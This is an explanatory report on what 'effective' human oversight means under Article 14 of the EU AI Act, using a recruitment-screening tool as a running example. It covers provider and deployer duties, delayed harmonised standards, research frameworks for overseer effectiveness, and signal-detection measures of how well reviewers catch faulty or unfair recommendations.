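# Defining and Measuring Effective Human Oversight under the EU AI Act

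## What Article 14 requires, and who has to show it

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of practices and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. One of these requirements is human oversight. Under Article 14, people must be able to "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, but the Act does not define "effectively" or provide a test for it.

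Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications and recommends which applicants to reject. An employer buys the tool and assigns a recruiter to check its recommendations before any rejection goes out. The company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The recruiter is the oversight person, who monitors the system and intervenes when it goes wrong. Eventually someone has to decide whether the recruiter's oversight is effective, which may be the company before it sells the tool, the employer before it relies on it, an authority after a complaint, or a judge.

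The Act almost certainly treats such a tool as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk example, and employment is one of the areas in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The recruiter's presence does not appear to change this classification. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems and base classification on the provider's intended use.

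### What the company has to build

Legislators have left *Article 14 Human Oversight* unchanged since they adopted the Act. It has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 sets out the core duty. High-risk systems must be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The word "can" is important because it means the company must sell a tool that a recruiter is able to oversee, while whether a particular recruiter does so is a separate question.

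Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This particularly includes risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. In recruitment, the obvious risk is discrimination. Suppose the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, and most of those applicants are women who took parental leave. The company's own testing may have missed this, and the recruiter is there partly to catch it. A recruiter who corrects misread dates but never notices the pattern is doing useful work, but contributes little to the purpose in paragraph 2. One example of foreseeable misuse is an employer giving four thousand applications to a single recruiter, who clicks "confirm"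 on each one without reviewing it.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The company might program the tool to make the recruiter open an application before confirming its rejection. It might also instruct the employer to limit how many cases one recruiter handles in a day. In either case, the company must identify the measure before the sale. If the recruiter later turns out to be overwhelmed, an investigator would want to know whether the employer ignored an instruction about caseload or the company never gave one.

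Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable the oversight person to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so as to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. The recruiter might need to know that the tool reads foreign diplomas poorly, and to notice a week in which it rejects nearly everyone who holds one.
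- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output in place of one's own checking. The Act mentions systems that give people recommendations as a particular concern, which is exactly the recruiter's situation.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist. A score of 40 could be a percentage, a rank or a distance from some past group of successful hires, and the recruiter has to know which.
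- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. For a screening tool, a safe state would presumably be one in which no rejection letters leave the building.

Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. The two-person minimum is the only number in Article 14, though it does not apply to the recruiter.

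### What the employer has to supply

Article 26(2) requires the employer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A recruiter who needs a manager's signature to overturn a recommendation, and whose bonus depends on speed, may lack authority and support even if the interface is good. Effective oversight therefore depends on both organisations, because the tool's provider cannot fix those working conditions and the employer cannot fix a screen that hides the tool's reasons.

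In July 2026 the EU amended Article 4 of the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but left Article 26(2) unchanged. Article 4 had obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They now have to take measures that support such literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. An employer that offers its staff a general course on AI may satisfy Article 4 and still have assigned oversight to a recruiter who lacks the competence Article 26(2) requires.

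The burden of showing compliance falls first on the company. Article 11 requires providers to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates how the system meets the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and that lets authorities assess whether it does. For a recruitment tool, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the firm that wants to sell the tool is the first to judge whether the recruiter can oversee it effectively. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to check conformity.

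### Where the text stops

Article 14 does not set a level of effectiveness for human oversight. It does not set the share of faulty recommendations that the recruiter must catch, or limit how many sound ones the recruiter may wrongly overturn.

It is unclear whether effectiveness depends on the means the recruiter is given or on whether recruiters can correct the tool in practice. Suppose the company has supplied explanations, a training module and an override button, and the recruiter confirms all of the first 900 recommendations. On one reading, the company has done its part, since paragraph 4 obliges it to enable the recruiter, who had every means to object, and it has no control over the employer's staffing. On another reading, a tool that attentive recruiters never manage to correct in practice is not one that they "can" effectively oversee. The second reading fits the article as a whole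 better, because the word "effectively" would add very little if a working override button were enough, and because paragraph 2 ties oversight to reducing risk. But applying it requires more evidence than the number of confirmations, since the recruiter was right to confirm all 900 recommendations if they were all sound.

The five abilities also differ greatly in how easy they are to check. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it. Checking whether the recruiter "properly" understands the tool's limitations means assessing what the recruiter knows, and the Act doesn't indicate how much knowledge is enough. Providers are therefore likely to document the buttons thoroughly but say little about understanding. Point (b) is weaker still because it requires only that the recruiter can remain aware of automation bias. A recruiter could define the term perfectly in a quiz and still confirm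 whatever the tool recommends.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five. This is sensible, since a tool that rejects applicants needs more oversight than one that sorts their letters by date. But the Act gives no scale for judging what is proportionate, and the company makes the first decision for its own product. Researchers have proposed four conditions that a person overseeing a system should meet. These would make "effective" more specific, but the Act doesn't require anyone to use them.

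### How a harmonised standard would help

EU product law commonly leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them through JTC 21, a joint committee of experts from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

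Once the standard is cited, a system built to it benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which would have to disprove conformity. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including human oversight, and a cited standard comes with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. The company could then show that its tool meets each clause, without first having to argue about what "effectively" means.

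However, the European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies describes the presumption as extending to Articles 9 to 15, and only so far as a standard covers them. If an oversight standard left out caseload, meeting it would prove nothing about caseload. Article 26(2) is outside that range, so the employer could not cite the company's conformity as proof that its own recruiter has enough training or authority.

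For similar reasons, courts could still have to interpret "effective". In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, the European Commission wrote that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant", but authorities may disprove that presumption. Suppose an authority finds that recruiters using a fully conforming tool miss most of its discriminatory rejections. If the company relied on the standard and the authority invoked Article 14, a court would have to decide what Article 14 requires. It could not rely on the standard alone, because the dispute would be about whether meeting the standard was enough. The same question can arise without a standard, since providers may choose another way to comply and then have to defend it against the wording of the Act. The Court of Justice of the EU makes the final decision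 on what that wording means.

### The new dates and the missing standard

The standards are overdue. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request and extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed that one too.

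These delays are a large part of why the EU changed the Act's timetable. Most of the high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Recital 40 of the amending Regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, attributes the postponement to late standards and the late establishment of national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the recruitment tool. They apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

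Some systems will be exempt for longer. A company that puts its tool on the market before the duties apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it makes a significant change to the design. Software companies revise their products often, so the length of this exemption may depend on which revisions count as significant. For AI in regulated products, the amendment also lets the Commission limit the application of specific requirements, including human oversight, where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

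So far the Commission has cited one standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A quality management system covers how a company organises its own work, so a company could run an exemplary one and still sell a tool that no recruiter can oversee. The other standards were still in development in late October, including the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. That draft was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

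To speed up the work, the standards bodies gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts in October 2025, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out these measures, which also allow a draft that does well in public consultation to skip the final formal vote. The standards bodies then leave comments from that consultation for the next edition, so they can publish a first edition with known objections unanswered. The process has also drawn criticism for being closed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to improve transparency around the development of AI standards.

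If the Commission has not cited an oversight standard by 2 December 2027, the company will have to argue that it complies based on the wording of Article 14 and any guidance the Commission has issued by then.

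## Checking the four conditions for an effective oversight person

A company that has to defend its tool on the wording of Article 14 needs an account of what "effectively" means. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that much of the later research builds on. It starts from the idea that people oversee risky systems to reduce risk, so oversight is effective if it serves that purpose. It then sets out four conditions for relying on a person to avert a risk. The person must have some action available that would avert it (causal power), know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), be able to carry the action out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). On this account, an oversight person is effective if and only if they meet all four conditions.

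They present this as one workable definition among several, since someone who valued oversight mainly for accuracy or accountability might choose different conditions. Their starting point is easy to defend for Article 14, because paragraph 2 gives oversight the same purpose.

### What each condition requires

Causal power means that the person can establish a "sufficient causal connection" to the system or its effects. A person lacks it if their stop button does nothing or their workplace routinely ignores their decisions. Sterz and colleagues call such options "pseudo-options" because choosing them has no effect. An option can be unattractive and still count, such as halting a whole production line. How much power a person needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough to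 override a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. The recruiter has causal power if overturning a rejection keeps the applicant in the running, but not if the hiring manager only ever sees a shortlist sorted by the tool's original scores.

Epistemic access means that the oversight person has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The person should know roughly what the system is doing, which risks it poses, how they can intervene and what would happen if they did. More information can sometimes weaken epistemic access. For example, a judge who sees a high risk score before deciding on a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit the score.

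The recruiter also needs some legal knowledge, because knowing that the tool passed the company's fairness test is not enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that an oversight person in hiring is not bound by the provider's statistical measure of fairness and should instead consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics.

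Self-control means that the person can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Lack of sleep or intoxication can have the same effect. A fast reaction can still count as self-controlled, as when someone slams the stop button just before a robot injures a worker. The recruiter's most likely failure is to look at the three-hundredth application of the day without taking it in.

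To have fitting intentions, an oversight person should want to reduce risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. The paper's example of failure is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This reviewer has the necessary power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. A recruiter could fail in a more ordinary way, by caring about filling a vacancy quickly and very little about who gets rejected.

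### Moral responsibility and competence

On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for something. The paper therefore shortens its definition to the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

The racist reviewer is fully responsible for the rejections but worthless as a safeguard, which is why the formula needs its second term, fitting intentions. A well-meaning recruiter whose overrides have no effect has fitting intentions but is not responsible for the rejections, and an employer who blames them is making them a scapegoat. Responsibility can also be shared, so an employer who had the power, knowledge and control to prevent a harm is responsible too. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating any of this as a definition of legal responsibility, which varies between areas of law.

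Two of the seven authors have since argued for a kind of responsibility that depends less on control, at least for AI agents. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that manages someone's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. Nobody could control each action without defeating the point of having the agent. They argue that the user is still answerable for what the agent does, in the sense that others can ask the user to justify the rules and limits set beforehand, because setting them was the user's chance to take precautions. Being answerable does not alone make the user blameworthy. The recruiter fits the 2024 account better, because the recruiter sees each application before the rejection goes out.

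Competence is not one of the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues take it to mean knowing how to do a task and being able to do it, which the conditions already cover. They treat competence as something that helps a person be effective, not as part of the definition of effectiveness. A competent person is more likely to gain epistemic access, keep their self-control and use their power well, and someone without the necessary competence will probably not be effective.

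Article 26(2) requires competence regardless, so an employer must still ensure that the recruiter is competent even if the recruiter meets the four conditions. Separating competence from epistemic access is also practical, because an employer can check qualifications and experience before the recruiter starts, while epistemic access depends on the case. A recruiter with twenty years' experience may still not know why the tool rejected a particular applicant.

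### Sixteen factors that help or hinder

To make the conditions usable, Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that tend to promote or hinder them. They group the factors by where they arise and mark which conditions each one affects.

| Where the factor arises | Factors | Conditions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Technical design | Intervention options, system adaptability, system understandability, interpretability of inputs and outputs, preselection of outputs to review | Causal power, epistemic access |
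| The oversight person | Training, domain expertise, conscientiousness, exhaustion, motivation, automation bias | All four |
| The working environment | Job design, role conflicts, independent thinking, accountability, time pressure | All four |

Preselection is a technical feature that may improve epistemic access. In hiring, a support tool could set aside the applicants whom the system has clearly assessed fairly, so that the recruiter has fewer cases to review and more time for each. However, if the tool misses an unfair assessment, the recruiter will never see it.

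Time pressure can reduce both epistemic access and causal power. A recruiter with ten seconds per application cannot learn much about it. In extreme cases, the chance to override an output may pass before the person can act.

Accountability can improve or weaken oversight. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if the recruiter has to file a report for every override but not for confirmations, they may let a doubtful rejection through to avoid the paperwork.

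Role conflicts threaten fitting intentions. In the paper's hiring example, an HR manager must invite only the best candidates but is also supposed to correct unfairness, which sometimes requires inviting people whose applications look weaker. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) adds that if no rejection can go out until the recruiter clicks "confirm", the recruiter is part of the decision process, and clicking does not in itself amount to oversight. One person can both take part in the decision and oversee it, but familiarity with the process may reduce their critical distance. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level, or designing the system to show where the recruiter's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

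According to the table, none of the five technical features affects self-control or fitting intentions. If that is right, even an excellent interface would give the provider no influence over these two conditions, which would depend on whom the employer chooses and how it organises the work. The table may understate what design can do. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The paper concludes that interfaces should also make oversight more motivating, which would give design some influence over intentions, but it did not test whether such interfaces lead people to catch more errors. Sterz and colleagues also say that parts of their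 table need considerable empirical research, so it is better read as a list of hypotheses than as a set of established effects.

### How the conditions compare with the Act

Four of the five abilities in Article 14(4) match the conditions fairly well. Disregarding an output (point d) and stopping the system (point e) require causal power and self-control. Understanding the system's limits (point a) and interpreting its output (point c) are forms of epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias (point b) matches less closely, and Sterz and colleagues connect it to both epistemic access and self-control.

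The comparison also shows that Article 14(4) covers the system's output but does not mention its input. A recruiter who sees a score of 40 but not the garbled CV that the tool scored may interpret the score correctly and still miss the error.

The Act has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, since it mostly regulates what people do, not why they do it. Sterz and colleagues suggest two partial substitutes. Point (b) has some bearing on intentions because automation bias may erode them, and the penalties in Article 99 encourage compliance. However, those penalties target organisations and may never affect a recruiter.

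Some evidence suggests that this gap matters. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to review the notices and in theory had the power and understanding to stop them, but management set volume targets and many employees passed notices on without proper review. The EDPS also reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests above fairness. A recruiter who isn't racist may still follow unfair recommendations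 to please their employer, and the employer could satisfy every point of Article 14(4) without noticing.

### How much is enough?

The definition requires a person to have "sufficient" causal power and knowledge, and "fitting" intentions, but Sterz and colleagues do not say how much is sufficient or what fits. They describe this vagueness as intentional and essential, since a factory robot and an admissions tool require different things of the person overseeing them. They also regard effectiveness as a matter of degree, so calling someone "effective" means that they are effective enough for their context. They write that how much effectiveness a given context requires is an important open question beyond the scope of their paper.

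This is reasonable for a general definition, but it limits how much the definition helps the recruiter's employer or a court. Both would know which four conditions to check and could identify clear failures, such as a stop button that doesn't work. In a middling case, where the recruiter understands the tool fairly well and has four minutes per application, the definition gives the employer or court little more guidance than Article 14 does.

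What counts as "sufficient" is also hard to determine. According to Sterz and colleagues, people have enough epistemic access if they know enough to achieve their relevant objectives. The objective here is to reduce risk, so the recruiter must know enough to catch the tool's harmful errors. This seems hard to establish without checking whether recruiters in that position do catch them. Applying the conditions therefore requires evidence about results, even though they seem to describe the person.

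Later work has not supplied a numerical threshold. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is prepared and placed to reduce AI-induced risks "substantially", and concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025. The seminar's working group on legal questions concluded that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement. For example, somebody has to decide how much discrimination a recruiter may miss.

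### Judging oversight by the harm it prevents

The EDPS defines effective oversight by its results from the start, as oversight that has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. It then adopts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues as necessary, but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. The EDPS does not offer this as a legal interpretation.

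The Dagstuhl seminar's working group on definitions, which included four of the seven people who wrote the 2024 paper, moved in the same direction. It kept the four conditions as factors that shape effectiveness, but held that oversight is effective only when it sufficiently reduces the risks. A recruiter could then meet all four conditions and still be ineffective, which the "if and only if" in the 2024 paper had ruled out.

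Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turned the seminar's work into a framework. They assess oversight by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system's operation. They also list preconditions for the two things an oversight person does. Monitoring, which they treat as a search for signs of trouble, has three:

- Information availability: the relevant signs must reach the person in time. The recruiter needs to see the original CV as well as the score.
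- Information detection: the person must be able to notice them. A warning in small grey type at the bottom of a crowded screen may not be enough.
- Information interpretation: the person must judge correctly what they mean. A gap in someone's employment may be parental leave.

Intervention has two preconditions. Oversight capability covers the person's authority, skills, understanding of the situation and willingness to act, as well as coordination with others. Intervention feasibility concerns whether a suitable action is available and how burdensome it would be. An overseer can feasibly overturn rejections all day if each one takes two clicks, but probably not if each one takes a half-hour meeting. These preconditions are more specific than the four conditions, and a designer could work through them one by one. However, they reduce fitting intentions to "willingness", which is only one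 part of oversight capability.

The framework also spreads oversight across at least three layers. Real-time oversight covers individual outputs, systemic oversight covers patterns over many cases, and compliance oversight covers legal and contractual duties. This helps with problems that no single recruiter can solve, such as a tool that marks down women who took parental leave. Each rejection may look defensible, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of them.

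Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting all this and tried it on four uses. One is a hiring tool that transcribes recorded video interviews and scores applicants from 0 to 100. Poor audio makes the transcripts worse, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks the audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant and can ignore the score. A technician watches for shifts in scores between groups, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Completing the template showed that responsibility could become diffuse between two formally designated overseers, which suggested that roles needed to be clearer. Someone checking only the four conditions could easily miss this, since they describe one person at a time.

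This is modest evidence, because the researchers filled in the template themselves and did not measure whether it reduced harm. In the completed hiring example, all three groups are told to intervene according to their training, duties and own discretion, so it contains no threshold either.

Defining effective oversight by its outcomes is also difficult because the company must show compliance before it sells the tool, when nobody has yet used it to reject anyone. Even after the tool is in use, counting harms does not show whether the recruiter prevented any. That requires an estimate of what would have happened without the recruiter.

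### An experiment on choice and felt responsibility

An experiment with a simulated delivery drone shows how much the two approaches can differ. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) recruited 280 people online and analysed the results of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second flights in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. They then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out any of the six actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. The right action was always among those left, except in the last flight, where every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

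Participants with only one available action, and therefore no real choice, felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups (H = 98.87, p < .001 across the four groups). Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four or six actions. The one-action group also gave lower ratings for perceived causal influence and knowledge. Yet it made the best decisions in the first nine flights, while the other three groups performed about as well as one another.

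The arrangement that avoided the most crashes left participants nothing to decide. It was also the worst by the four conditions, since participants could only approve the system's choice or reject everything, and rejecting everything could not save the drone. The good results also depended on the researchers having made the support system perfectly accurate. A recruitment tool that hid the "invite" button whenever it was confident would prevent the recruiter from correcting its mistakes. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains.

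The results fit the idea that responsibility depends on causal power and knowledge, but they only weakly support the formula. The participants were not experts, and nothing real was at stake. The experiment did not vary their intentions, so it could not test the formula's second term. Most importantly, it measured how responsible people felt, while the formula concerns how responsible they are. None of the participants could prevent the final crash, yet those with several useless actions to choose from felt more responsible than those with only one. Similarly, if an employer asks recruiters whether they feel responsible for rejections, some could say yes even though their overrides change nothing.

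## Measuring whether overseers catch errors

One way to test whether recruiters catch bad recommendations is to give them recommendations that someone has already checked, some of them faulty, and record which ones they object to. Asking recruiters how responsible they feel does not show whether they catch errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that reliable error detection is crucial for effective oversight, and propose studying it with signal detection theory. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

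Signal detection theory comes from experiments on perception, such as asking people whether they heard a faint tone. A listener who always answers "yes" never misses a tone, but may have poor hearing. The theory therefore measures how well someone tells a tone from silence separately from how readily they answer "yes". Recruiters can differ in the same two ways. One may object to many recommendations because they are good at spotting faults, and another because they distrust the tool and object to nearly everything.

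### Four outcomes and two measures

For an oversight person, the "signal" is a faulty output. Each recommendation the recruiter reviews has one of four outcomes:

| | Recruiter objects | Recruiter confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is faulty | Hit | Miss |
| Recommendation is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The term "correct rejection" is confusing in recruitment because it means that the recruiter was right not to object to the tool's recommendation, even if that was to invite the applicant.

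The hit rate (H) is the share of faulty recommendations that the recruiter flags, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of sound ones flagged by mistake. Calculating either requires ground truth, an independently established right answer for each application. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the following formulas to turn the two rates into measures of sensitivity (d′) and the response criterion (c):

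- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point below which that share of the standard normal distribution lies. This distribution is the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28.

The formulas assume that every recommendation gives the recruiter some impression that something is wrong, and that faulty ones give a stronger impression on average. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for sound recommendations and one for faulty ones. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between their peaks, so a recruiter with a d′ of 0 is guessing. The response criterion (c) is the point at which the recruiter starts to object, measured from halfway between the peaks. A recruiter with a high c rarely objects.

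If a recruiter confirms every recommendation, their hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, and z has no finite value at zero. An investigator therefore can't calculate a usable d′ from a record of 900 straight confirmations without some adjustment, even if they know which recommendations were faulty.

### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose the recruitment tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and two recruiters each review all of them. Recruiter A catches 40 of the errors but overrides 95 sound recommendations. Recruiter B catches 25 errors and overrides 19 sound recommendations. A's hit rate is 80% and false-alarm rate is 10%, so A's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. B's hit rate is 50% and false-alarm rate is 2%.

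| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B | Never overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Sound recommendations overridden, out of 950 | 95 | 19 | 0 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 2.05 | – |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.22 | 1.03 | – |
| Final decisions that are right | 89.5% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | 105 | 44 | 50 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1 | 295 | 519 | 1,000 |

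The recruiters are almost equally good at telling faulty recommendations from sound ones, but B needs much more evidence before objecting. If the employer looks only at accuracy, B appears the better reviewer, and A appears worse than someone who confirms every recommendation without opening an application. Sound recommendations outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate adds more mistakes than a high hit rate removes.

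A becomes the better reviewer if missing an error is a little over five times as bad as overriding a sound recommendation. If it is 20 times as bad, the weighted total of A's mistakes is 295 and B's is 519.

The theory also gives the criterion that would keep a reviewer's total cost lowest:

c = ln[(sound outputs ÷ faulty outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

For someone with A's sensitivity, this is about 1.39 when the two mistakes are equally bad and about −0.02 when a miss is 20 times as bad. In the second case, A's total of 295 is already close to the lowest possible, about 281, so telling A to be more suspicious would achieve little. A would have to get better at recognising errors, perhaps with clearer information or more time per application.

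The recruiters' results do not show whether a miss is twice or 20 times as bad as a false alarm. That depends partly on what an override does. If it sends the application to a colleague for a second look, a false alarm takes up a few minutes, but if it fills the last interview slot, a better applicant may miss out on an interview. Someone has to judge how the harms of misses and false alarms compare before deciding which recruiter provides better oversight.

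### When the error is unfairness

The recruiter can check the CV to see whether the tool misread a date. Unfairness has no comparable answer to check against, and Langer and colleagues point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet the job's requirements. The tool recommends inviting exactly those 100 people. This is unfair if fairness means inviting equal shares of men and women, but fair if it means treating equally qualified people alike. If a recruiter objects that the tool favours men, the objection counts as a hit under the first standard and a false alarm under the second. For Article 14, the standard should presumably follow EU non-discrimination law, but that law relies on context, so it is hard to turn into an answer key.

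*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by teaching people a standard before testing them. In four of its five online studies, participants had to find questionable decisions. In the main version, they learned from examples which employees of a company deserved a pay raise. The researchers did not tell them the rule, which was that the average of an employee's three performance scores had to be above 3.5. Participants moved on once they had predicted 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions correctly.

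They then reviewed 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors, each shown with the employee's scores, name and portrait, and flagged those that might be biased. All the decisions were close calls, and in the first study a quarter of them broke the rule. The 247 participants in that study had an average d′ of 1.66 and c of 0.15, which corresponds to flagging roughly 75% of the decisions that broke the rule and 16% of those that followed it.

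These results are fairly good for close calls, but the participants had just practised a simple rule, which recruiters rarely have. They were also judging human supervisors, so people who review an AI system's decisions might behave differently.

The design also shows why a reviewer can't always see unfairness in a single case. In the first study, the panel denied raises to half of the women who deserved one and to none of the deserving men. In the third, it denied them to 24 of 64 deserving women and 24 of 64 deserving men. A woman wrongly denied a raise looks the same in both studies, although only the first panel treated women worse than men. Similarly, a recruiter could have a high d′ on individual applications and never notice that the tool marks down women who took parental leave. Finding such patterns is the purpose of the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe.

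### What affects sensitivity and the criterion

Langer and colleagues group the factors that may affect detection of unfairness into those related to the task, the system and the person. Separating sensitivity from the criterion matters because problems with each call for different remedies. Jakob and colleagues suggest training people to recognise signs of discrimination when sensitivity is the problem. If the criterion is the problem, correcting people's beliefs about how common discrimination is may help more.

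The harm a decision causes seems to affect the criterion much more than sensitivity. Participants in the pay studies flagged denied raises more readily than granted ones, whether or not the employee deserved the raise. In the third study, which had 487 participants, the criterion differed by 0.41 between the two kinds of decision and sensitivity by only 0.07. A separate group, asked to award the raises themselves, leaned towards granting them by a similar amount. Participants may therefore have flagged denied raises because they were generous about who deserved one, rather than because harm made them suspect discrimination.

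Stereotypes also affected the criterion. Participants needed less evidence to flag a raise denied to a woman or granted to a man than one granted to a woman or denied to a man. Jakob and colleagues found no such difference in sensitivity. When the panel favoured women instead, this tendency shrank to about zero but did not reverse. Participants had partly learned the panel's pattern without fully abandoning their expectations. A recruiter who expects bias against women may be slow to object to a tool that wrongly rejects men.

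Rare errors are harder to catch. In *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022) asked 187 people, mostly students, to act as recruiters and check information that an AI system had supposedly extracted from five CVs. The information contained 20 errors for some participants and five for others. The first group found 93.8% of the errors on average, and the second found 87.7%. A provider that improves its tool may therefore make the remaining errors easier to miss.

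These hit rates are high partly because the task was easy. The original CV was on the screen, and each error was a misspelt or plainly wrong entry. Braun and colleagues scored participants only on the share of errors they found, so someone who marked every entry as wrong would have scored 100%. Without false-alarm rates, we cannot tell whether rare errors made people less able to tell errors from correct entries or less inclined to object.

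Research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage or tumours on scans, suggests that the criterion plays a part. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine how the criterion shifts when targets are rare. They note that fewer than 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target. A shift like this could make recruiter A behave much like recruiter B, whose sensitivity is almost the same. An employer that tested A on a batch full of errors might then overestimate how many A would catch in ordinary work.

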